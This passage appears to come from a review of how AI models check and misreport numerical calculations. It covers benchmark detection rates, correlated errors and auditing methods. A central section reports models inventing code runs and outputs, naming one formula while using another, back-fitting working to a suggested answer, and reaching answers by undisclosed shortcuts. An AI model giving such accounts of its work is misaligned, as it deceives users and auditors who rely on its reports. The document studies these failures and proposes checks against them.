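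Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to find models that fail differently. They measured how similarly two models write by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their answers, after removing what character frequencies alone explain. They then compared the wrong answers of all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten other benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. A checker that writes very differently may therefore still share some mistakes, about half as many as one that writes similarly.

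Adding more models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Two wrong answers can easily match on a multiple-choice question. In a numerical calculation, a match is good evidence against a random slip, but not against a wrong method that both calculations share, like those in the trap tasks.

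### Checking with and without the working

MedPhysBench also measures how well models check numerical work. For five of its ten kinds of calculation, the model has to judge a colleague's result. In a *worksheet check*, the model gets the inputs and every numbered step. In a *result check*, it gets only the inputs and the final number. Both formats use the same cases, so comparing results between them shows the effect of seeing the working. Neither check is independent in TG-114's sense, because the model can't verify the inputs it is given.

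Each format has 150 correct calculations and 150 with one planted error (75 of each for GPT-6 Astra and 75 of each for Claude Fable 5.1). The planted errors are 44 omitted factors, 58 wrong formulas or quantities, 14 unit slips and 34 arithmetic slips. Later steps follow correctly from the error, and the final result always falls outside the tolerance band. A program that redid only the arithmetic on each line would find the 34 arithmetic slips, or 23% of the errors.

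The *detection rate* is the share of wrong calculations that a checker rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct ones that it rejects. The last column gives the share of faulty worksheets for which the model also named the first wrong step.

| Model | Worksheet: detected | Worksheet: false alarms | Result only: detected | Result only: false alarms | First wrong step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
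| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 1% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 0% | 97% | 1% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 5% | 97% | 25% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% | 76% |
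| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 42% | 92% | 36% | 73% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 61% | 95% | 71% | 29% |

The first five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors with at most 4% false alarms in both formats. Most of their misses in result checks came from a flaw in the test. In seven cases, the colleague had reported a different quantity, such as the setting for the whole course of treatment instead of one session, and the question didn't specify which to report.

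More than half of the errors changed the result by over 20%. A checker that does no calculation and only rejects unusual-looking results would catch 37% of the errors, with a 5% false alarm rate.

Hiding the working led six of the other seven models to raise more false alarms. The increase was statistically significant for GPT-6 Luna, Mistral Large 3 and the two gpt-oss models. A model with no steps to read has to do the calculation itself, and if it makes a mistake, it may reject a correct result. Nusrat tested this explanation by simulating a checker that rejects any result differing from the model's own answer to the same problem. For five of the seven models, the simulated false-alarm rate was within 2.7 percentage points of the real one. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3 rejected far more correct results than their own mistakes could explain.

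Seeing the working can also mislead a checker. GPT-6 Luna missed 11 of the 44 omitted factors when it saw the worksheet and none when it saw only the result. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both accepted two worksheets that used a 20 °C reference temperature instead of 22 °C, but rejected the results when they saw them without the worksheets.

Locating errors was much harder for the models of 2024 and early 2025. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models wrong solutions to mathematics problems and asked them to find the first wrong step. On school-level problems, GPT-4o found it 54.5% of the time, and 63.6% when it also had the correct solution. On harder problems, the figures were 39.3% and 43.7%.

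Rewriting the correct solution to follow the student's approach helped most of the models, which suggests that they had trouble matching up two solutions that took different approaches. A model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to its ability to find the error in the student's solution.

The five best checkers in MedPhysBench identified the first wrong step in at least 99% of the faulty worksheets without a reference solution. Newer models probably account for much of the improvement, but the tasks also differ. MedPhysBench's worksheets follow a standard procedure in numbered steps, whereas a student may solve a problem in an unusual way.

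### One missing correction

A high detection rate can hide a type of error that models tend to overlook. The main test included only one planted case of the missing distance correction, and four of the ten models given it in a result check did not detect it. Nusrat then tested this error directly, giving six models 20 sets of inputs.

The correction is needed because the calibration gives the machine's output at a point slightly further from the radiation source than the treatment point. In the public problem described earlier, the distances are 101.5 cm and 100 cm. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the dose at the nearer point is (101.5 / 100)² = 1.030 times as high, which accounts for the 3% error in the setting. The faulty worksheets omit both the factor from the formula and the step that calculates it, so recomputing the printed lines finds no error.

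GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 got all 20 settings right in their own calculations and identified the missing correction in all 20 faulty worksheets. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the correction from all 20 of its own calculations. It accepted 17 of the faulty worksheets and all 20 wrong results, and it rejected 19 of the 20 correct results, each time proposing the setting without the correction. Its recomputation agreed with the colleague's wrong number because both omitted the correction. It had caught all 44 omitted factors in the main test's worksheets, so its weakness is this particular correction rather than omissions in general.

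Claude Opus 5.5 made a different kind of mistake: it could apply the correction but sometimes dropped it when checking someone else's number. All 20 of its own calculations were right, but it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results and rejected 6 of the 20 correct ones. In five of those rejections, it proposed the setting without the correction. GPT-6 Luna did something similar with worksheets, accepting 16 of the 20 faulty ones even though it applied the correction in 17 of its own calculations.

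One remedy is to have such a model calculate the value before it sees the colleague's number, then have a program compare the two. This comparison would have rejected all 20 wrong results using Opus's own answers, but accepted all 20 using Sonnet's. Nusrat chose this error after seeing models miss it, and the 20 problems are variations on one calculation, so the test doesn't show how common such failures are.

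### How many alarms point to a real error

Half of the calculations in these checks were wrong. In ordinary work the share is usually much smaller, and that changes what an alarm means. If a share p of the calculations is wrong, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that point to a real error is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Claude Sonnet 5.5's result checks flagged about 99% of wrong results and about 11% of correct ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 calculations, of which 1% are wrong.

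| Calculation | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Correct | 1,089 | 8,811 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,188 | 8,812 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,188 alarms, 99 are real, or about 8%. (Nusrat gives 9%, using the unrounded rates of 98.7% and 10.7%.) If 10% of the calculations were wrong, half the alarms would be real.

An acceptance is much more informative, since only one of the 8,812 accepted calculations is wrong. But this holds only if real errors are as easy to detect as those in the test, which were mostly large. If the checker makes the same mistake, as with Sonnet's missing correction, its acceptance is no evidence that the calculation is right.

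When errors are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends largely on the false-alarm rate. With the worksheet visible, Sonnet's false-alarm rate was 2%, and a third of its alarms would be real. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct results, but its true rate could still be as high as 2.4%. Nusrat conservatively estimates that as few as 28% of its alarms could be real.

A second checker can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an auditor acts on an alarm only when a second checker with the same detection and false-alarm rates confirms it. If the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated, the second confirms 98 of the 99 real errors and about 120 of the 1,089 false alarms, so 45% of the confirmed alarms are real. If the two always make the same mistakes, the second confirms every alarm and the share stays at 8%.

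### Finding an error and repairing it

After an alarm, somebody still has to find the right value. Polat and colleagues measured detection and repair separately for their correction step, in which a program supplies the reference value whenever a model's answer differs from it. The share of answers that are still wrong afterwards is

e₁ = e₀ × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e₀) × f × b

Here e₀ is the initial error rate, d is the detection rate, and r is the share of detected errors that the model repairs. In the second term, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the share of false alarms that lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

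For molecular formulas, 22% of the answers were wrong at the start. The program detected 82% of the errors, and the models repaired 97% of those. Leaving out the second term gives

0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.045

The formula therefore predicts that 4.5% of the answers will still be wrong, and the researchers observed 4%. Perfect repair would have lowered the prediction only to 4.0%, whereas perfect detection would have lowered it to 0.7%. Detection was also the main limit for other chemical quantities. The models repaired between 80% and 97% of the flagged errors, but the program flagged as few as 19% of the errors in formation energies.

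Repair was easy because the program supplied the correct value. In another test, the researchers also flagged formation energies when a model's repeated answers disagreed. This raised the detection rate from 19% to about 94%, but only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after another attempt, and overall accuracy did not improve. For one model, Claude Sonnet 5, the method also flagged 94% of the correct answers.

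The second term of the formula matters when most answers are already right and the checker has to work out its own corrections. In Nusrat's result checks, all 16 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's false alarms included a wrong replacement value. If a laboratory with a 1% error rate adopted such corrections automatically, it would fix most of its real errors but replace about 11% of its correct results with wrong ones, so the formula gives a final error rate of about 11%.

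### Agreement between calculations that share a source

Nusrat also recomputed MedPhysBench's reference answers to check them. With the help of an AI coding assistant, he produced a second program for every calculation from the benchmark's specification and the printed questions, without reference to the first program's solving code. On 60,000 problems, the two versions' answers never differed by more than 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in relative terms, about the size of a computer's rounding errors.

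This agreement didn't show that the answers were right, because both programs followed the same specification. The specification contained the half-value-layer rule that departs from NCRP Report 151, so for some treatment-room walls both programs differed from the report by more than 1%, trillions of times more than they differed from each other.

The second version was still useful because it showed that five questions, including the one about the walls, allowed more than one defensible method. Nusrat removed that ambiguity by stating a rule, but chose one that departs from the NCRP report. The departure was evident only from outside sources, namely the report itself and published examples. The code reproduced four published machine settings to within 0.3%, but Nusrat could not obtain published examples for six of the ten kinds of calculation.

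For AtmosCoder-Bench, Ran and colleagues used the textbook's printed answer as the reference answer where one was available. Otherwise, they required models from three developers to derive the same value independently. An expert then repeated the agreed calculation for every problem.

The benchmark's hardest problems show why the expert is needed. Sixteen configurations attempted each problem three times. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value, and on one about the density of water vapour, 21 dropped the same factor. Fewer than ten runs got either problem right, so a vote would have made the wrong answer official. On a third problem, the 36 wrong answers spanned more than forty orders of magnitude and no nonzero value appeared twice, so a match between two nonzero answers would have been good evidence that they were right.

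Requiring models to agree also biases the choice of problems, because a problem without a printed answer can enter the benchmark only if the models can solve it. Two of the models that Ran and colleagues later tested had helped select these problems.

Disagreement is often more useful than agreement because it shows an auditor where to look. Some conflicts between the models and the textbooks turned out to come from misprinted answers. Ran and colleagues audited an older benchmark with 67 question templates and found defective answer keys in 19. In nine of these, two models that had solved the problem without seeing the key both contradicted it.

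### What running code verifies

An interpreter will execute a wrong formula, and it will also accept inputs from the wrong source. *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (Godara and Gupta, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about scanned documents. It selects a passage, has a language model write an arithmetic expression, and evaluates the expression with 40-digit precision. In the final test, it found both the right answer and the right passage in only 8.61% of 1,730 tasks.

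One of those questions was about a spreading virus. The text-recognition software had merged the relevant passage into another block, so the system solved an unrelated problem about potted flowers. Greater precision could not have corrected this error. Godara and Gupta examined only individual cases, so it isn't known how much of the low score came from choosing the wrong passage.

In the factory-smoke problem in AtmosCoder-Bench, GPT-5.5's program ran without error but used the wrong formula, with a different set of dispersion coefficients from the one the question required.

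A checker with an interpreter also has to run the right calculation. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decide whether an answer matches a reference when the two have different forms, such as a formula and a decimal. The model could use a Python interpreter and a unit converter. After the first stage of training, 76% of the verdicts it reached with these tools were correct. A second stage that rewarded correct tool use raised this to 90%. The tools had not changed, so the gain came from how the model used them. This kind of check also depends on the reference being right.

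The check has to cover the final number as well as the values that go into it. Polat and colleagues gave models 52 tasks whose answers depended on a value that a program could verify, such as a molar mass calculated from a molecular formula. Correcting only these values did not significantly change accuracy, which was 83% before and 80% after. When the program also calculated the final quantity and supplied it if the model's answer differed, accuracy rose to 90%.

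An auditor can test a program by changing one input and running it again. Ran and colleagues did this with their reference programs and rejected any that ignored an input or had the answer typed in. In the rate-constant problem, raising the temperature from 25 °C to 35 °C should increase k from 0.725 to about 1.94 per second. A program that still returns 0.725 isn't using the temperature.

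## Reported values that were never computed as described

A solution can give a correct number but a false account of how the model got it. In the rate-constant problem, a model might write "I ran the code and got 0.956 s" when it actually remembered or guessed the half-life. The value is correct, but a reader who sees that claim will probably check less, and one who reuses the described method on another problem may get a wrong answer.

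False accounts of how a value was computed take three main forms. The response may describe a code run that never happened. It may name one method when the model used another. Or the model may start from an answer that the user supplied or that it guessed, and generate steps that lead to that answer.

### Code runs that never happened

Ran and colleagues searched the stored responses from AtmosCoder-Bench for claims that a computer had run something. The search flagged 26 responses, and two experts confirmed that ten of them described runs that never took place. Eight of the ten came from the two ClimateGPT models, and two came from Qwen-3.6-27B, a small Alibaba model. The ClimateGPT models are adapted to climate science and scored below 5% on the benchmark.

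In one response, ClimateGPT-70B wrote out a session with a grading program that doesn't exist, ending in a value of 1,500,000. The answer passed because the benchmark ran the model's actual program, which gave the correct value of 0.000005. Someone reading only the text would have seen a value 300 billion times too large.

Another ClimateGPT response showed two sessions that both ended in 0.05 and so appeared to confirm each other. But one gave 0.05 as the value of √(0.0333 × 9.81 × 50 / 300). The correct value is 0.233, so a calculator is enough to show that the result was invented.

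Qwen's case is harder to spot. It listed nine outputs, some with 15 or more digits, and added, "The code produces these." The real output differed in the seventh digit. The model had predicted its program's output very well without running the program.

An invented program output can also hide a mistake. Ran and colleagues re-examined an older benchmark in which a model wrote a program with a reversed formula, then reported an output of 3.87. The program would have returned about 4.63, but 3.87 matched the correct multiple-choice option, and the grader accepted it.

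The search found no invented runs in frontier models, but it covered only a few of them, mainly GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. It also skipped the reasoning text and could have missed claims that were worded unusually. In 2025, however, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool to do so.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had experts read solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One solution claimed an exhaustive check that a number was prime, but the number is 23² × 1,867, so dividing by the first nine primes would have shown that it was not. An automatic judge accepted the claim, and an expert disproved it by doing the arithmetic.

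### One set of coefficients named, another used

The factory-smoke problem shows how to catch a switch of method. A stack 10 m high emits 10 grams an hour of trimethylamine, a gas that people can smell at 5 × 10⁻⁷ g/m³. The wind blows at 2 m/s on an overcast night, and the question asks how far downwind people can still smell the gas. At ground level directly downwind, the concentration is

C = Q / (π u σy σz) × exp(−H² / (2σz²))

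Here Q is the emission rate in grams per second, u is the wind speed and H is the stack height. The dispersion coefficients σy and σz describe how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically, in metres. They grow with distance, and published formulas for them differ. The question required Turner's formulas, but many models used Briggs's. In the table, x is the distance in metres and X is the distance in kilometres.

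| Coefficients | σy | σz | Greatest distance | Concentration at 470 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner (a published fit) | 68 X^0.894 | 33.2 X^0.725 − 1.7 | 0.545 km | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ g/m³ |
| Briggs | 0.08x / √(1 + 0.0001x) | 0.06x / √(1 + 0.0015x) | 0.470 km | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ g/m³ |

When models answered in prose, 23 responses used the Briggs formulas, and 21 of those called them Turner's. GPT-5.5 with reasoning was among the models that mislabeled them. An auditor can detect the error by solving the problem with both sets of formulas. An answer of 0.470 km matches Briggs and is 14% below the Turner result. A quicker check is to put 470 m into the Turner formulas. The concentration there is still 24% above the threshold, so people further away could smell the gas.

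Ran and colleagues describe this as misreporting that makes an answer look compliant. The numbers show the mismatch but not a motive, since a model that had learned the Briggs formulas under the wrong name would write the same thing. The researchers left this problem out of their statistics on the limits of frontier models because both sets of formulas are published fits to the same charts. Using the Briggs formulas might have counted as a difference in convention if the question had left the choice open and the solution had named them correctly.

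A program can also label a value correctly and then misuse it. In one of the trap tasks, a comment in GPT-5.5's program correctly described a heat flux of 0.67 as an average over a layer of air, but the next line used that value in a formula that needs the surface flux. The flux fell steadily to zero at the top of the layer, so the surface value was twice the average. The program returned 2.80 m/s instead of 3.53 m/s.

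### Working written back from an answer

The most direct evidence that a model can fit its working to an answer comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025), which traced how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced its output. The model sometimes performed the steps it described, but in other cases it made them up or worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested to find steps that led to it.

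Anthropic got a model to misdescribe how it reached an answer by asking for help with a hard mathematics problem and including an incorrect hint. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news account, reports that without the hint, the model wrote that it had used a calculator when it had guessed.

An auditor usually can't look inside the model, but back-fitting to a wrong answer can produce errors that show up when the numbers are recomputed. Suppose a user asks for the half-life at 25 °C and mentions that a colleague got 0.80 s. To reach that answer, a model working backwards needs k = 0.866, an exponent of 30.077 and an RT of 2,493.6 J/mol. It could write 8.314 × 298.15 = 2,493.6, and every later line would follow correctly. The true product is 2,478.8, only 0.6% lower, so the error is easy to miss without redoing the multiplication.

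Working back-fitted to a wrong suggested answer must contain an incorrect step, a wrong input or formula, or a number with no working behind it, because correct steps from correct inputs can't lead to a wrong answer. If the suggested answer is right, every line may be right too, and recomputing them would then find no errors.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, by Yuan, Mang and colleagues, describes a related pattern in which a solution jumps to the correct result without a valid derivation. Their experiments link these jumps to answers the model has recalled.

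### Solution hacking

Ren and colleagues at Alibaba use the term *solution hacking* for a correct answer that a model reaches by taking a shortcut at an essential step, bypassing the reasoning the problem is designed to test. The model might search numerically instead of deriving the result, try candidates until one fits, or infer a general rule from a few cases. It might also recall or guess a formula or answer and then check it only for consistency.

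A solution doesn't have this error just because it uses a different but valid method, cites an established theorem, covers every case, or uses numbers to confirm a result it has already derived.

In one example, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fits. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its working didn't rule them out.

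The researchers gave eleven models competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set written by experts. Three language models judged the 3,528 solutions by majority vote, and none judged its own work. They flagged 28.3% of the competition solutions and 37.4% of the exam solutions, compared with 2.2% in a separate set of easy problems. The table covers seven of the models.

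| Model | Correct answers | Share of those reached by a shortcut | Correct without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 gets the most answers right, but Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get more right without relying on a shortcut. Newer versions usually take fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7. Opus's rate then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8.

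Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. With those error rates, the reasoning holds only if more than about 30% of solutions contain a shortcut. Below that, false alarms would outnumber misses, so the low rates for Kimi and Gemini may be too high.

A model can also take a shortcut and report it accurately. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. An auditor can still trust the answer, because a number has only one prime factorisation and the solution openly describes the method.

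Instructions can make shortcuts less common. The researchers told three models how their solutions would be judged and let them say they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. The share of solutions with a shortcut fell from 22.3% to 12.6%, and the models declined 13.1% of the problems. The share of correct answers without a shortcut hardly changed, from 34.7% to 35.1%.

### When code replaces the reasoning

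A Python interpreter can make a model's answers more accurate but its explanations worse. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems for which Python is useful but can't supply the whole solution. With an interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, and o4-mini's from 45.1% to 64.4%.

The researchers then compared the reasoning behind correct answers. Solutions written with the interpreter omitted 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% for those written without it. GPT-5, acting as judge, chose the version without the interpreter 52.4% of the time. Both differences are small, and the judge chose the interpreter version more often for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.

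The gap generally widened as models ran more code. Harder problems may explain part of this, because they could make a model both run more code and reason less clearly.

In a typical failure, the model tries many values and presents the minimum it finds as the answer, without proving that no smaller value exists. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues accept code for an exact calculation if the solution also gives the necessary derivation. An auditor can likewise check whether the code calculated a step in the argument or replaced one.

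### Testing the account

Five checks cover most false accounts of a calculation:

1. Ask for the code and its log. The log must come from the system that ran the code, because a model can write a convincing one itself.
2. Run the code again with the inputs given in the solution.
3. Compare the printed values with the executed ones digit by digit. Any ordinary tolerance would have accepted Qwen's invented outputs. A difference in only the last of 16 digits may come from the software.
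4. Change an input and see whether the intermediate values move as they should.
5. Look for more digits than the method could yield. A solver who read σy and σz off a printed chart couldn't get a distance of 0.47029 km, so those digits point to a formula.

Changing an input can expose back-fitted working even when the auditor doesn't know the right answer. Suppose the auditor asks for the half-life again at 35 °C, without mentioning 0.80 s, and the new solution gives RT as 2,562.0. That is 2.7% higher than the earlier 2,493.6, but RT should have risen by 3.4%, the same as the temperature in kelvin. At least one of the two values is therefore wrong.

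The test also catches programs that ignore an input. One trap task asked for the divergence of the wind, a measure of how fast air spreads apart, at 80° north on a spherical Earth. DeepSeek-V4-flash wrote a program that took the latitude as an input but never used it. The program returned 0 instead of −17.8 in the question's units. At 45° north the correct value would be −3.1, but the program would still return 0.

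Some inputs should have no effect on the result. A half-life of this kind doesn't depend on the starting amount, so a program that returns the same half-life for 1 gram and 2 grams is correct. When Ran and colleagues ran an automatic version of the test on their 436 approved reference programs, it flagged 62 for having an input that didn't affect the result. They treat a flag as a reason to check the program, not as proof of a fault.

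A method may also work under the original conditions but fail under new ones. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 position paper, examined 28 attempts by AI agents to rediscover a known result in a particle-physics simulation. In eight, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it broke down when conditions changed. A small change to one input may not reveal this, so it helps to try a value near the edge of the method's range.

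MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich, describes another method for developers who can see a model's full reasoning. It measures how early in that reasoning the model can already give the answer. A very early answer suggests a shortcut, though it could also mean the question was easy.

### Brief accounts and false ones

A solution can omit details without being false. If it shows an exponent of 30.3 and then k = 0.725, when 30.3 would give 0.693, the model may have recalled the answer, or it may have calculated with the unrounded exponent and rounded it only for display. Asking for the exponent to four decimals can help distinguish these cases.

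The order of the steps is also weak evidence. People often state a result first and justify it afterwards, and a model may do its calculation in hidden reasoning and then write a tidier version. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. In its tests of larger models, up to 72% of the explanations that failed the usual test for one kind of hint were faithful by a second measure, but for another kind of hint nearly all still failed.

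An auditor should call an account of how a value was computed false only if it includes a specific claim that the evidence contradicts, such as a run that is missing from a complete log or a named formula that doesn't give the printed value. The sentence "The half-life is 0.956 s" doesn't describe how the model got the number, so if the value is right, an auditor can object only that the working is missing.

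## Whether a discrepancy changes the conclusion

People usually calculate a number to decide something. Suppose an engineer can use the reaction in the rate-constant problem only if its half-life is below 0.98 s. The full-precision answer, 0.956 s, meets that requirement, but the model-style answer, 1.00 s, does not. An engineer who relied on the model would reject a suitable reaction solely because of rounding, even though every line of the solution passes the strict test.

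Suppose the same solution also makes an arithmetic slip and prints RT as 2,467.6 J/mol instead of 2,477.6. The next line still gives the exponent as 30.3, which follows from the correct value, whereas the misprinted one would give 30.4. The slip therefore doesn't change the half-life of 1.00 s.

A discrepancy is *consequential* if it changes the conclusion or decision for which somebody computed the number, whatever its cause. Slips and rounding artefacts can both be consequential or harmless:

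| Cause | Changes the decision | Leaves the decision as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | RT = 2,468.8 instead of 2,478.8, used in every later line: 1.08 s instead of 0.957 s | RT = 2,467.6 instead of 2,477.6, not used later: 1.00 s either way |
| Rounding artefact | Exponent shortened from 30.2547 to 30.3: 1.00 s instead of 0.956 s | R shortened to 8.314: 0.957 s instead of 0.956 s |

Whether an error changes the conclusion depends on its direction as well as its size. Rounding made the half-life 4.7% too long, which is within a 5% tolerance but enough to make the process fail the requirement. In the earlier chain, swapped digits made the half-life 10% too short, which is outside that tolerance, but the resulting 0.858 s still meets the requirement. Here only an error that lengthens the half-life by more than 2.6% can change the decision.

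An audit report therefore needs to record the cause of a discrepancy separately from its effect on the conclusion. Readers use the cause to fix the error and the effect to judge whether to reopen the decision. The misprinted RT is still worth correcting, because somebody may copy it into another calculation.

### Carrying a correction to the end

To find the effect of a discrepancy, the auditor corrects the value, recomputes everything that depends on it and compares the new conclusion with the old one. If there are several discrepancies, the auditor corrects each one alone and then all of them together. Two errors that each lengthen the half-life by 1.5% don't change the decision on their own, but together they lengthen it by 3%, which does.

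When the calculation is rerun with R rounded to 8.314 and the temperature to 298 K, the half-life is 0.972 s and the process still passes. It fails only when the solver rounds the exponent to 30.3, so the exponent is the value that needs correcting.

Working backwards from the limit also shows whether the rounding matters. A half-life of 0.98 s corresponds to an exponent of ln(0.98 × 10¹³ / ln 2) = 30.28, and any larger exponent means failure. The printed 30.3 could be a rounded value from either side of 30.28, so even careful calculation in the later lines can't recover the answer from it. Printing the exponent as 30.25 would have been enough.

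### Testing the extremes of rounded inputs

The inputs of a problem may also be rounded. The auditor can then check whether the conclusion holds at every combination of the inputs' smallest and largest possible values, called the *corners*. The conclusion is robust to rounding only if it holds at every corner.

In the rate-constant problem, A = 1.00 × 10¹³ can stand for anything from 0.995 to 1.005 × 10¹³, and an activation energy of 75.0 kJ/mol for anything from 74.95 to 75.05. If the temperature is exactly 25 °C, there are four corners:

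| Activation energy | Half-life with A = 0.995 × 10¹³ | Half-life with A = 1.005 × 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 74.95 kJ/mol | 0.941 s | 0.932 s |
| 75.05 kJ/mol | 0.9799 s | 0.970 s |

All four meet the requirement, one of them by less than a ten-thousandth of a second. If "25 °C" means 25 to the nearest degree, the half-life could be anywhere from 0.886 s to 1.03 s, and the conclusion is no longer robust. The auditor needs to know how closely the thermostat holds the temperature before drawing any conclusion about the process.

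Passing at every corner (every combination of the inputs' extreme values) proves that a conclusion holds across the whole range only if the result always moves in one direction as each input grows. The half-life meets this condition because it falls with A and temperature and rises with the activation energy. A counterexample is x(10 − x), where x is reported as 5 but could be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5. The expression equals 24.75 at both ends of that range and 25 in the middle, so it would stay under a limit of 24.9 at both ends but exceed it in the middle.

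### Correct limits and impossible designs

A model can get every number right and still draw the wrong conclusion. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave twelve models engineering problems in October 2026, some of which asked about impossible designs. One family concerned a steel beam that collapses above a certain load, and the other a turbine disk that bursts above a certain speed. Two separate programs computed each limit. The researchers then set the load or speed at a chosen *margin*, which they define as

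m = d / c − 1

where d is the stated load or speed and c is the limit. A positive margin means that the design can't exist. (By the same formula, the process has a margin of −2.5% at full precision and +2% in the model-style solution.)

Each beam problem had four quantities to find. Three don't depend on the stated load, but the fourth is the bending moment that remains after the load is removed, which doesn't exist if the beam has collapsed. The model had to end its reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". In separate questions, the researchers asked only for the limit, to see whether the model could calculate it. The table covers six of the models.

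| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Limits calculated precisely enough (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

None of the six rejected a possible design. The last three accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse, although their typical error in calculating a limit was at most 0.014%. In one case the load factor was 2.211 and the limit about 1.701. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit, but still gave a value for the remaining moment and reported the problem as solved.

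Rounding could excuse some of these misses. Nothing in the problems indicated that the inputs were exact, and every impossible beam with a margin of 3% or less becomes possible under some permitted rounding of the inputs. The beams with margins of 10% or more stayed impossible for every combination of the highest and lowest input values that rounding permits. Yang and Wang are right not to treat this as proof, because they had not established that the limit always moves in one direction as the dimensions change.

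A different reading of the problem could excuse other discrepancies. Two beam sections of unequal strength meet at the middle support. Standard theory uses the weaker one there, but the problem did not say so. Using the stronger section makes 14 of the 20 designs possible. The other six are impossible under both readings and at every corner tested. Opus 5 rejected one of these six, and Opus 4.8 rejected none. When the researchers added the missing rule to all 20 problems and declared the data exact, Opus 5 still accepted 15 designs, though it stated in 13 of those replies that the design was impossible.

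How the question was asked made a large difference. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new, impossible designs when it had to give a full answer with a single status. When asked only whether the structure could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 and raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted six of 20 impossible beams in full answers, but it also rejected all of them, with no false alarms, when asked only that question. Giving Opus 5 a Python tool made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 replies that wrongly reported success, its code had printed a limit below the stated value.

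The study covered only two kinds of problem, and the best current models passed nearly everything, so the failure rates are weak evidence about engineering work in general. But an auditor loses nothing by asking the model about the conclusion as a separate question. Yang and Wang suggest this as a safeguard for automated systems, though they haven't tested whether it improves such a system overall.

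### P-values on either side of 0.05

Researchers separated harmless discrepancies from consequential ones in published science well before they audited language models. Statcheck, which recomputes p-values from the statistics printed beside them, marks a mismatch as an *inconsistency*. It marks a *gross inconsistency* if the printed and recomputed values fall on different sides of 0.05, the threshold below which many fields count a result as statistically significant.

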